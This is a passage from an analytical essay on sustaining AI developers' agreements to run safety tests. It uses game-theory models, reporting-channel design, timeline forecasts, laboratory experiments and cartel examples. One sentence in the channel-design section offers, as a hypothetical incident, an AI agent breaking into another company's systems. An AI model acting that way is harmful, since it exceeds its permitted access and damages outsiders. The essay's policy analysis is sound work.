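### Separate channels for learning and enforcement

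AI developers could use a protected channel to learn from failures and a named one to enforce their agreement:

| | Protected channel | Named channel |
|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Near misses and unintended incidents inside the company | Whether the developer finished the agreed tests; incidents that harm outsiders |
| Recipient | A body with no power to punish | A regulator or auditor |
| What other developers see | Lessons and descriptions without names | Named findings |
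| Use against the developer | None, except for excluded events | Penalties |

To prevent a failure from recurring, other developers need a detailed account of what the model did and why the safeguards failed. Enforcing an agreement on testing takes less detail, because developers mainly need to know whether each company finished its tests, which an auditor can check.

Removing names would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot, because the company is easier to recognise. Protection would have to come mainly from legal limits on how regulators and courts could use the reports. The developers would also have to avoid tying punishments to the number of protected reports. If they all agreed to punish a rise in that number by rushing, a developer would again be worse off for reporting honestly.

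### Would developers send everything to the protected channel?

Developers might file protected reports to try to keep evidence out of the named channel, but under the aviation rules this would not work. A report to NASA does not replace any report that other rules require, and the FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere. Under similar rules, an AI developer that filed a protected report would still face audits and complaints from outsiders.

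The boundary between the channels should depend, where possible, on facts that outsiders can observe. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, that company can report it, so the developer cannot pass the incident off as an internal near miss. When nobody outside the developer can see an incident, regulators lose little by offering protection for reporting it, since a developer that expected punishment would probably have kept quiet.

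The waiver of penalties is easier to exploit. Suppose an auditor has a 10% chance of exposing a rushing developer each quarter. The regulator cannot tell deliberate breaches from accidents, so it waives the penalty whenever a developer has filed a protected report and has had no violation in the past five years. A developer could rush and file reports until the auditor exposes it, after ten quarters on average. It could then be careful for five years (20 quarters) and start again. It would rush a third of the time and never be penalized.

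Excluding deliberate breaches from protection would prevent this if the regulator could identify them. Skipping an agreed test is usually deliberate and may leave evidence in release approvals and test logs. A model's unexpected behaviour is more likely to be accidental, so it is a better candidate for protection.

The FAA's scheme for companies has further safeguards. Inspectors check whether a violation has the same root cause as an earlier one, and the FAA may refuse later disclosures about a recurring problem. If the FAA rejects a report because the violation was reckless or intentional, it can use everything in the report as evidence, so a company takes a serious risk if it discloses a deliberate breach to escape a penalty.

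The same rule could discourage honest developers from reporting. A company may say nothing if it is unsure whether the regulator will call its mistake reckless. ASRS largely avoids this problem because the FAA never sees the protected reports, but that also means the FAA cannot use them to make a particular company fix what went wrong.

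## Is cutting corners the equilibrium of a single round, and how patient are developers?

Under the collapse result of Pai and colleagues, play moves towards an equilibrium of a single round, but that equilibrium need not be dangerous. It is dangerous in the ten-developer game because a developer always does better by rushing than by taking care. Under other assumptions about competition, taking care can also be an equilibrium, or a single round can decide the whole contest.

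### Three versions of a single round

The first game in the table below is the one used so far, a prisoner's dilemma.

The second is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to be careful if enough others are. Suppose a developer loses more from an accident when its rivals are careful, because customers can then switch to a safer developer. Rushing reduces its payoff by an extra 0.3 × (share of the other nine who are careful).

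In the third game, developers race for a decisive lead, and one round picks the winner. If anyone rushes, one of the rushing developers wins, each with an equal chance. If nobody rushes, all ten have an equal chance. A careful winner always succeeds, while a winner that rushed has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 0.2. (The calculations for these games, here and below, are illustrative and come from no published source.)

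| Other developers who are careful | Prisoner's dilemma: care / rushing | Assurance game: care / rushing | Race: care / rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.14 |

In the assurance game, a developer does better by taking care when at least five of the other nine do. Universal care is therefore an equilibrium of a single round, and it survives even if developers learn nothing about each other, because it doesn't depend on the threat of punishment. Universal rushing is also an equilibrium. A developer that expects the others either all to take care or all to rush should take care if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that they will all take care. A noised total can supply that confidence, since even at ε = 0.5 it nearly always distinguishes ten careful developers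 from none, so privacy does little harm to this group.

In the race, rushing is better in every row. There is no later round to respond in, so exact, named evidence would be as useless as a noised total. But this result depends on how bad it is to lose. If each loser got at least 0.44 instead of 0.2, a developer would gain nothing by rushing alone, and the race would become an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It includes a similar variable, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner-takes-all).

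Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five conditions that make cooperation easier in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They are high trust that others will cooperate, a shared upside if everyone does, low exposure for a developer that cooperates alone, low advantage for one that defects alone, and a shared downside if everyone defects. The advantage of defecting alone differs most between the three games. When the other nine developers are careful, rushing yields a payoff 0.14 higher than care in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.22 higher in the race, but 0.16 lower in the assurance game.

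Some statements by the heads of AI companies suggest an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer universal care to universal rushing. The two games differ in whether a developer would keep to a pause that it could secretly break.

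### What happens when rivals know each other's capabilities?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a single round. Each of n teams draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so when μ is high, capability matters more than taking risks. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

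If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(en), capped at 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e, also capped at 1. At that level, the second team cannot gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The most capable team therefore takes large risks when the second team is close behind.

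Their formulas give these chances of disaster for ten teams:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 9% | 38% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 76% | 58% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest. In the first two rows, each increase in information raises the risk. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the last row, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than only its own.

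The information in this model is about rivals' capabilities. No team can respond to a rival's carelessness, because the game ends once the winner builds its AI. The result therefore gives a reason to hide which developer's models scored highest on tests of dangerous capabilities, but not whether a developer finished its safety tests. A clearing house could publish whether each developer finished its safety tests while withholding the capability rankings.

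According to the literature review in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also study how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety.

Sharing research can have the opposite effect from sharing scores. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, labs slow down to the pace they would choose together. They all work from the same frontier, so none can gain a lead. A lab that sees a rival's high score learns that it has a close competitor but gets no help catching up. In the same model, the prize for leadership seems to cause most of the danger, since removing the contest for it closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between labs that race and labs that coordinate.

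In both models, more competitors usually increase the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams always raise the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows them all. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters enough, because a team with low capability is then less likely to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab may put a smaller share of its computing power into research as competitors join, but the total risk still rises in the calibrated cases.

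### Models in which developers watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh note that the race in *Racing to the Precipice* is static, so it does not address how competitors observe and respond to each other's conduct. Their own two models let firms respond to each other over time.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until each stops for good, and only further advances at the frontier create a risk of disaster. When that risk is high enough relative to the profit from advancing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they never go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

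Trust also matters. If each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm can wait for its rival to stop before stopping itself. This may destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed of AI development, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Starting from the point where capabilities and safety are level, both firms prefer pacing themselves to racing if

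λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

Here λ is the effective yearly risk of disaster if both developers race, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both advance at full speed. If racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, pacing lowers growth by 10 percentage points. Pacing is worthwhile if it avoids a yearly risk of at least 10%.

Racing can be an equilibrium even when both firms would prefer to pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when the risk is high, and both are equilibria in between. More patient firms can sustain pacing under a wider range of conditions. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities until deployment, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

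These two models support the view that developers need timely information about each other. But in both models the information is accurate once it arrives, so they do not show how much random noise an agreement could withstand.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a repeated game in which two human players each choose safe or unsafe development every round. Each earns 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Unsafe development also advances a player by 1.5 steps instead of one, and the player with the most progress at the end wins a prize. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each further round has a 0.2 probability of being the last. The danger is that the winner may suffer a setback.

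Within a round of this game, both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a return to unsafe play is not a punishment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race to more than two companies, with language models as players. In that version, a company that suffers the setback loses everything it earned during the race.

### Putting a number on δ

A developer discounts next year's payoffs partly because the contest may be over by then. If the contest ends with probability x each year, this alone gives a discount factor δ of 1 − x for yearly periods and (1 − x)^(1/4) for quarterly ones.

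Forecasters disagree widely about x. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 10 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, which was then about 14 months away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then.

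The next table assumes that the contest ends when the AI in each forecast arrives. The last column adds financial discounting at 10% a year.

| Forecast | Yearly chance that the contest ends | Yearly δ | Quarterly δ | Quarterly δ with 10% yearly discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 65% before 2028 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| AI Futures Project, 35% before 2028 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
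| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2% | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

The value of 0.9 per quarter used in most of the earlier calculations is therefore close to the slower end of the AI Futures Project's range. Under the institute's forecast, ordinary discounting matters more than the end of the contest.

In the institute's survey, which ran in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes. This is a reason to give more weight to the faster forecasts, but those forecasts can also change quickly, and developers' patience could fall just as quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts sharply within three months, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic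 was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. If an agreement on care delayed the end of the contest, it would raise δ, and the agreement would be easier to sustain. Developers that expected the agreement to fail would discount the future more heavily, which could help make it fail.

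The contest also may not end when such AI arrives. Developers might keep competing and caring about their reputations afterward, or one might gain a decisive lead before then.

### When is the horizon too short for perfect monitoring?

In the ten-developer game, perfect monitoring sustains care if δ is at least 0.26. Under even the fastest forecast in the table, δ is well above that, whether developers respond quarterly or yearly.

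Delay reduces this margin. If nobody can respond to a breach for some time, a developer that rushes once will keep rushing until they can. Let d be the discount factor over the whole delay. The breach does not pay if

0.14 × (1 − d) ≤ 0.4 × d,

so d must again be at least 0.26. Without financial discounting, cooperation therefore fails if the contest has more than a 74% chance of ending before the others respond. Under the fastest forecast, the longest tolerable delay is about 18 months. At the slower end of the AI Futures Project's range it is about three and a half years, and under the institute's forecast it is more than 60 years.

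A breach in January could take a year to appear in a yearly report like California's, so under the fastest forecast even a perfectly revealing report would leave only a small margin for sustaining care. Less reliable evidence would leave a smaller one. At a quarterly δ of 0.79, the noised count with ε = 0.5 and the audits with a 10% chance are both at the threshold for sustaining care.

The value of winning matters even more. Suppose the contest ends in any quarter with probability h, and the winner receives a prize W. Everyone has a 10% chance of winning if all ten behave alike, but a lone rushing developer has a 50% chance. With no other discounting, perfect monitoring sustains care if

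0.14 + 0.4 × h × W ≤ 0.4 × (1 − h)/h.

A higher h makes the rushing developer more likely to win before anyone can respond, and shortens the punishment. Under the fastest forecast, h is about 0.21, and care fails if the prize is worth more than about seven years of a developer's earnings under full cooperation. At the slower end of the AI Futures Project's range, h is 0.09 and the limit is about 45 years. A lasting lead in AI could plausibly be worth more than seven years of such earnings, so under the fastest forecast the prize could cause an agreement to fail even if it would have survived the noise alone.

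These calculations assume that the end always comes as a surprise, because care would unravel if developers knew the last quarter in advance.

### Developers who always rush

Some developers might ignore the agreement however strong the incentives. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and how many others take each action. Each player may be a "bad type" that always defects.

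An ordinary player can imitate a bad type. If a large group expects some defectors but does not know how many, one more defector hardly changes what the group sees. The group cannot punish every defection, because it would then almost never cooperate. But if it tolerates defectors, ordinary players do better by defecting too. This argument holds even with perfect monitoring, no matter how patient the players are.

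In the developers' game, a rushing developer earns 0.2 more than a careful one in the same quarter. Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula then limits the average rate of care among ordinary developers to

(1 + 0.2)/0.2 × Δ = 6Δ,

where Δ measures how much one extra bad type changes the probabilities of the group's possible compositions. If bad types occur independently, it equals the probability of the most likely number of them among the other players. With a 10% chance that each developer is a bad type, Δ is about 0.04 for 1,000 developers, so ordinary ones can be careful at most a quarter of the time. For ten developers it is 0.39, and the formula sets no limit.

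The problem still affects a small group. Suppose the ten developers see an exact count of careful developers and accept a first count of nine or ten. If the count is lower, or later falls, they all rush forever. An ordinary developer that poses as a bad type from the start goes unpunished if the other nine are all ordinary, which has a 39% chance. There is also a 39% chance that exactly one of them is a bad type, in which case the impostor causes the agreement to collapse. The impostor gains 0.14 per quarter if it succeeds and loses 0.34 if it fails, so patient developers are better off not posing. The agreement survives with a probability of 74%.

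If the ten developers accepted a first count of eight, a developer would gain by posing. A group of 100 could tolerate at most seven rushing developers under the same kind of rule, and its agreement would survive only 21% of the time.

If the ten know that exactly one developer will always rush, the effect depends on the stage game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, the δ that the nine others need rises only from 0.26 to 0.29. With six such outsiders, the remaining four need a δ of 0.78.
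- In the assurance game, care remains an equilibrium for the other developers with up to four outsiders.
- In the race, one outsider is enough to end care even if losing is not very costly. If losers get 0.8, universal care is an equilibrium, but once one developer rushes, a second raises its own payoff from 0.40 to 0.45 by joining it.

Identifying the outsider doesn't help unless the others can act against it. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), players can be identified, so rewards and punishments can depend on what each did. Cooperation still fails in a large group if a player who always defects is sure to earn more than the group's average, by a margin that grows with the share who cooperate. The developers' game has this property because a rushing developer always earns 0.2 more than the careful ones.

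In their example of a public good, voluntary payments to contributors cannot solve the problem when some players never contribute or pay. Involuntary fines on non-contributors can solve it, as can an outside payer who has enough money, is known to be rational, and pays only contributors. A government that bought AI services only from developers that had finished their tests could play a similar role.

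Groups could also split up to avoid defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggest this in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* for players who meet in random pairs, though the players would lose some gains from trade. Splitting up would help AI developers less if they shared one public reputation, because an outsider's accident would still harm the careful group.

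## What happened when other groups saw totals, noisy signals or named results?

The theory describes players who calculate exactly what they would lose from a breach. Real people may forgive a bad signal or cooperate when they have nothing to gain by it. Laboratory experiments can measure how much this matters, because the experimenter controls the payoffs, the noise and the chance of another round. Records from real industries lack that control but cover decisions with much larger stakes.

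### Cooperation as a published number becomes noisier

One experiment used a signal very similar to the developers' noised count, although its purpose was not to test differential privacy. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round the game had a 10% chance of ending, so δ was 0.9. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if neither did, while a lone defector earned 28 and the other player 15. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained 3 points, a third of the 9-point surplus from cooperation, which is almost the same proportion as the 35% in the developers' game.

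Except in the treatments with exact information, players did not see their partner's choice, and they learned their earnings only when the game ended. Both saw a single number, which averaged 20 if both cooperated, 18 if one did and 16 if neither did. The computer added Laplace noise to this number. One player's choice moved the average by 2, so noise of scale 4, for example, gives ε = 0.5 with γ = 0. (The values of ε for the experiments in this section are illustrative calculations and come from no published source.)

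| What players saw | ε | Most of the surplus a symmetric agreement can keep | Surplus the students kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's exact choice | No limit | 100% | 85% |
| Number with noise of scale 1 | 2 | 95% | 77% |
| Number with noise of scale 4 | 0.5 | 49% | 70% |
| Number with noise of scale 10 | 0.2 | None | 47% |
| Nothing | 0 | None | 27% |
| Exact choice, but a new partner every round | – | None | 42% |

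The third column shows Aoyagi and Fréchette's own predictions. The formula from Pearce and colleagues, used earlier for the ten developers, gives the same figures.

In line with the theory, each increase in noise reduced cooperation, and the differences were statistically significant. With practice, students cooperated more in the treatments where cooperation can last in theory and less in the others. At ε = 0.2, below the threshold of about 0.29 for this game, they did not cooperate significantly more than students who changed partners every round and so had no lasting relationship to protect.

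The amounts fit the theory less well. Students kept less of the surplus than they could have when the signal was clear, and more than the theory allows when it was noisy. Much of the excess is probably ordinary goodwill, since students kept 42% even when they met a new partner every round. Aoyagi and Fréchette also chose payoffs that encourage cooperation. They note that cooperation in one-off games was little more than 5% in another experiment with different payoffs. Nobody knows which baseline is closer to how competing companies behave.

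The 47% at ε = 0.2 is consistent with the collapse result of Pai and colleagues, because η is 1.8 there and the theorem rules out no outcome at that value. When players see nothing, the theorem does apply and predicts that everyone defects. Students in that condition still kept 27% of the surplus, though this share declined as they gained experience.

In most of the noisy treatments, the rule that best described the students' play was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cut-off and defect if it was below. They therefore went back to cooperating after a good number. Under the best theoretical agreement, both players instead defect forever after the first number below the cut-off.

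### Signals that both players see, or only one

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested theorists' expectation that private signals would make cooperation much harder. The 206 participants, at New York University, again played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs with δ = 0.9, in which defecting gained 36% of the surplus.

In one treatment, players saw each other's choices exactly. In the other two, the computer generated a signal of each player's choice, and the signal was wrong 10% of the time (an ε of about 2.2). Under public monitoring both players saw both signals, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other player's choice.

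| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public, 10% errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private, 10% errors | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session. Across all rounds, private monitoring did not produce significantly less cooperation than either other treatment, and public monitoring with errors produced significantly more cooperation than perfect monitoring.

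Players seem to have managed this by being lenient. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies punished the first defection, but with noisy signals the most common ones let a single bad signal pass. If both players had defected forever after the first bad signal, the pair could have kept only 37% of the surplus, because errors would have quickly ended cooperation. In the journal version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise.

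Leniency is a limited remedy because it depends on informative signals. With an ε of 2.2, far above the threshold for cooperation in a game like this, players could ignore some signals and still respond to a persistent defector. At ε = 0.3, even several bad signals in a row would be weak evidence of defection.

People may also respond less to a signal when it is less reliable. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama in which players with more accurate private signals changed their behaviour more after a bad one. That is a sensible way to judge evidence, but in the simplest equilibrium for private signals, players must react more strongly to a bad signal when breaches are less likely to show, because a weaker reaction would not deter them. If developers behaved like these players, extra noise would weaken deterrence both by hiding breaches and by making other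 developers respond less to bad signals.

Private monitoring also does not work as easily in groups as it does in pairs. Duffy and Ochs studied groups of 6 and 14 in which players met a new partner each round and saw only that partner's choice. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, these groups could not sustain cooperation even when it was theoretically possible.

Talking before play may help groups cooperate. In a newer experiment, *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found that it produced very high cooperation at the start and, with perfect monitoring, was enough to keep cooperation high. Frontier developers can agree openly on what care requires, so they would probably start with less confusion than students who never speak.

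### Exact totals in larger groups

In the basic developers' game, with no lapses, an exact total can sustain care in a group of any size. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, tested a similar situation with 448 students at Purdue University, about half of whom played the version described here. The students played in groups of two, four, eight or 32. In every round, the computer paired them at random within their group, and one member of each pair could give up 6 points so that the other gained 12. Nobody knew who their partner was. After each round, everyone saw what share of the pairs had cooperated.

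That share was exact, so a single refusal to help was always visible. The game continued after each round with a probability of 93%, which was high enough, in theory, for the students to sustain full cooperation at any group size by threatening to stop helping after the first refusal. But *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports that cooperation fell from 70.7% in pairs to 49.1% in groups of four, and fell further in larger groups, to 28% in groups of 32.

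Camera and colleagues suggest two reasons why larger groups cooperate less. People find it harder to return a favour directly, because the chance of meeting the same person in two successive rounds falls from 100% in a pair to 3.2% in a group of 32. Larger groups also contain more varied people, who are less likely to settle on the same rule. A third reason is probably that a group of 32 nearly always contains somebody who refuses to help, and that person has the same effect as a developer that always rushes.

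Other experiments find no effect of size. Artinger and Vulkan (2016), in *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, found similar overall cooperation in groups of four to 100. Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, compared groups of 100 and 1,000 people. Once a day for two weeks, players decided how many of 10 points to contribute to a common pool. When they saw the group's average, contributions were almost the same at both sizes, starting near five points, rising slightly and then declining.

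The experiment by Pereda and colleagues is better evidence that people in very large groups remain somewhat generous than that an exact total can enforce an agreement. Contributing was unusually attractive because each point contributed was worth ten to the group as a whole, whereas help in the Purdue experiment only doubled in value and care in the developers' game triples in value. Contributions also fell after the first few days, which suggests that the published average did little to hold people to a common standard.

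Pereda and colleagues also showed some groups of 100 how many people had contributed each amount, without the average. Many people then gave everything, and many gave nothing. In the two groups that saw only this breakdown, 21% and 15% of people always gave at least eight points, compared with 9% in the groups that saw only the average. A breakdown shows cooperative members that they are not alone, without naming anyone, while an average can hide this. The two breakdown groups played under identical conditions, so the gap between their results is a reason for caution.

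### Does it help to identify people?

In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari studied groups of four whose members met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Bigoni and colleagues report that cooperation was 81.5% when players could see their partner's identity and past actions, and about 59% when they could not. Players met each other equally often in both versions, so the difference comes from the information.

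Records helped less when people had to pay for them. In a later experiment by Camera and Casari, also in groups of four, a player could buy an accurate record of an unnamed partner's past conduct before deciding whether to help. In another version, the person who needed help could pay to make the partner's choice visible to future partners. Cooperation was 48.2% with no records, 37.5% when players could buy records and 49.4% when they could pay to make choices visible. Among developers that rely on each other to buy audits or publish complaints, access to evidence might change little unless they use it routinely.

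*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) combined experimental results to compare group totals with individual information. It covered 71 studies of public goods, with 5,565 participants, and 18 studies of firms competing on price or quantity, with 1,339. The groups had more than two members, stayed the same throughout a game and could not communicate. All the games had a fixed number of rounds.

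In the public-goods experiments, telling players the group's total contribution had no detectable effect. Telling them what each member contributed raised contributions by about six percentage points, after adjusting for how much a contribution returned to the contributor. Telling them how much each member *earned* lowered contributions by about 12 points.

Showing individual earnings also reduced cooperation in the experiments with firms, and the effect remained when Fiala and Suetens excluded studies designed to test feedback. They suggest that players may copy whoever earned most, who in a public-goods game is always somebody who contributed little. Showing totals seemed to encourage collusion among firms, but this result did not hold once those studies were excluded.

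This supports publishing whether each AI developer finished its safety tests, but not how much it gained by skipping them, although rivals would see some of those gains anyway.

The six-point effect is much smaller than the 22-point difference in Camera and Casari's groups, possibly because a fixed number of rounds gives players less future cooperation to protect, which makes information about each other a weaker deterrent. Fiala and Suetens also mostly compared different experiments, which may differ in ways they could not measure.

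### Rewards that do not require names

In another version of the Purdue experiment, Camera and colleagues gave the students tokens that had no value of their own. A player could offer a token in return for help, and the helper could spend it later with somebody else. Players could ignore the tokens, but many began to help only in exchange for one. Cooperation then no longer fell as groups grew.

A token rewards the person who helped without revealing who that person is, so individual incentives can still work under anonymity if the reward is given at the time of the help. In a follow-up study, *Partners or Strangers?*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari let participants choose between fixed partnerships and larger groups that offered higher payoffs. Without money, participants were reluctant to join the larger groups, and cooperation collapsed when they did. It recovered only when a stable monetary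 system emerged.

Developers would find this hard to copy. In these experiments, each act of help had one beneficiary, who could hand over the token. When an AI developer takes care, the whole industry benefits, and none of the beneficiaries has a particular reason to reward that developer. An outside body would have to supply the reward, and would need to know which developer had earned it.

### Punishment when the records are sometimes wrong

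Targeted sanctions do well in theory, even when an auditor sometimes accuses a careful developer. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) gives a reason for caution. In its experiment, 339 students at the University of New South Wales played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, every student had 20 points to keep or contribute, and a contribution gave each of the three members 10 points. A student therefore earned 20 points if nobody contributed and 30 if all three did.

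In some groups, everyone saw each member's true choice. In others, the public record showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution", but it never showed a contribution for a student who had kept the points. A "no contribution" record was therefore ten times as likely for a student who had kept the points as for one who had contributed, so it was about as strong evidence as the fallible audits of the ten developers.

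In some groups, students could also punish each other. A student could spend up to five points on each of the others, and each point spent took three points from the target under standard punishment or six under severe punishment.

| Punishment available | Accurate records: contribution rate | Accurate records: average earnings | 10% errors: contribution rate | 10% errors: average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
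| None | 28% | 22.8 | 20% | 22.0 |
| Standard | 62% | 23.7 | 48% | 19.1 |
| Severe | 88% | 25.5 | 80% | 23.5 |

With errors in the records, standard punishment more than doubled contributions but left students worse off on average than if nobody had contributed or punished. They earned 24.8 points per round before the cost of punishment, which took away 5.7. The evidence that standard punishment is worse than no punishment is somewhat mixed, because a direct comparison of groups found no statistically significant difference but Ambrus and Greiner's regression did. Severe punishment produced far more cooperation, but its costs left earnings about the same as with no punishment.

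The theoretical penalties for the ten developers performed much better because they were just large enough to deter rushing and fell only on the developer with the adverse finding. The students followed no such rule, and some punished members whose records showed a contribution, even in the first round, when there was nothing earlier to retaliate for. Contributors who were punished became less likely to contribute in the next round, and the drop was larger when the punishment was harsher.

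A regulator could avoid part of this waste by fixing penalties in advance and collecting them as fines, so that the money is not lost. It could also let a developer appeal before paying. But if developers decided how to punish a rival, for example by excluding it from joint projects, they might repeat the students' mistakes. A developer excluded after an honest mistake might conclude that being careful is not worth the effort.

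### What large groups and cartels do in practice

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers, who account for over 90% of Canadian production. Sugaya and Wolitzky use it as an example of cooperation in a group far too large to rely on the threat of a general breakdown. The federation monitors each member's sales. If a producer breaks the rules, the federation may search their premises and impound the syrup, and the producer can face fines, legal action and eventually the loss of the farm.

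This fits the prediction that large groups need individual monitoring and targeted sanctions. Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that fear of starting a price war does not seem to be why individual producers cooperate. However, we cannot conclude from one surviving cartel that a similar group with only a published total would have failed. The state also backs the federation, which makes it more like a regulator with strong penalties than a group of developers enforcing their own agreement.

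Members of smaller cartels have also gone to considerable trouble to see each other's figures. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research by Harrington and Skrzypacz on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. Members shared their sales figures and used sales between companies to transfer profits, so they had both named evidence and a way to penalise a single member. The graphite cartel's members, by contrast, shared only totals, so named figures are not essential in a small group.

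The American railway cartel of the 1880s is the best-studied case of collective punishment, and it only partly fits the theory. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette's summary, Ellison found that prices in cooperative periods were much closer to the monopoly level than earlier researchers had estimated. He also identified several events that helped set off price wars. But the punishments he estimated were too weak to deter cheating, and he found signs that some members secretly cut their prices, which no firm does in the standard model.

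If AI developers used a similar arrangement, they could not assume that every bad total was a false alarm, because some members might misjudge the threat of punishment and rush anyway. The others would then learn too late that the punishment was too mild, since a total would not show whether anyone had rushed, or who.

These cartels cooperated to raise prices at their customers' expense, whereas an agreement on safety tests could benefit people outside the industry. The enforcement problem is similar, however, and Sugaya and Wolitzky also point to beneficial cooperation with the same features as the syrup federation. In Elinor Ostrom's studies of farmers, fishers and herders who share natural resources, the groups typically monitor individuals accurately and direct sanctions at rule-breakers.

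These groups monitor things that are much easier to observe than care in AI development. A federation can count barrels of syrup, and a fisher can see a neighbour's boat. An auditor can check that a developer ran the agreed tests, but will find it much harder to tell whether the developer looked seriously for problems or chose tests that its model would pass. Aviation's confidential reports help people learn from such failures, but airlines do not use them to hold each other to an agreement.

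Frontier developers have some advantages over these groups. There are only about a dozen of them, compared with thousands of syrup producers, and computer logs could give auditors a detailed record of what each one tested. Unlike the students, they can write down the standard of care and agree on penalties before anyone breaks it. But a developer that thinks the next release could decide the whole contest has less reason to protect its record than a student who could start another game a few minutes after losing one, or a syrup producer who expects a harvest every year.
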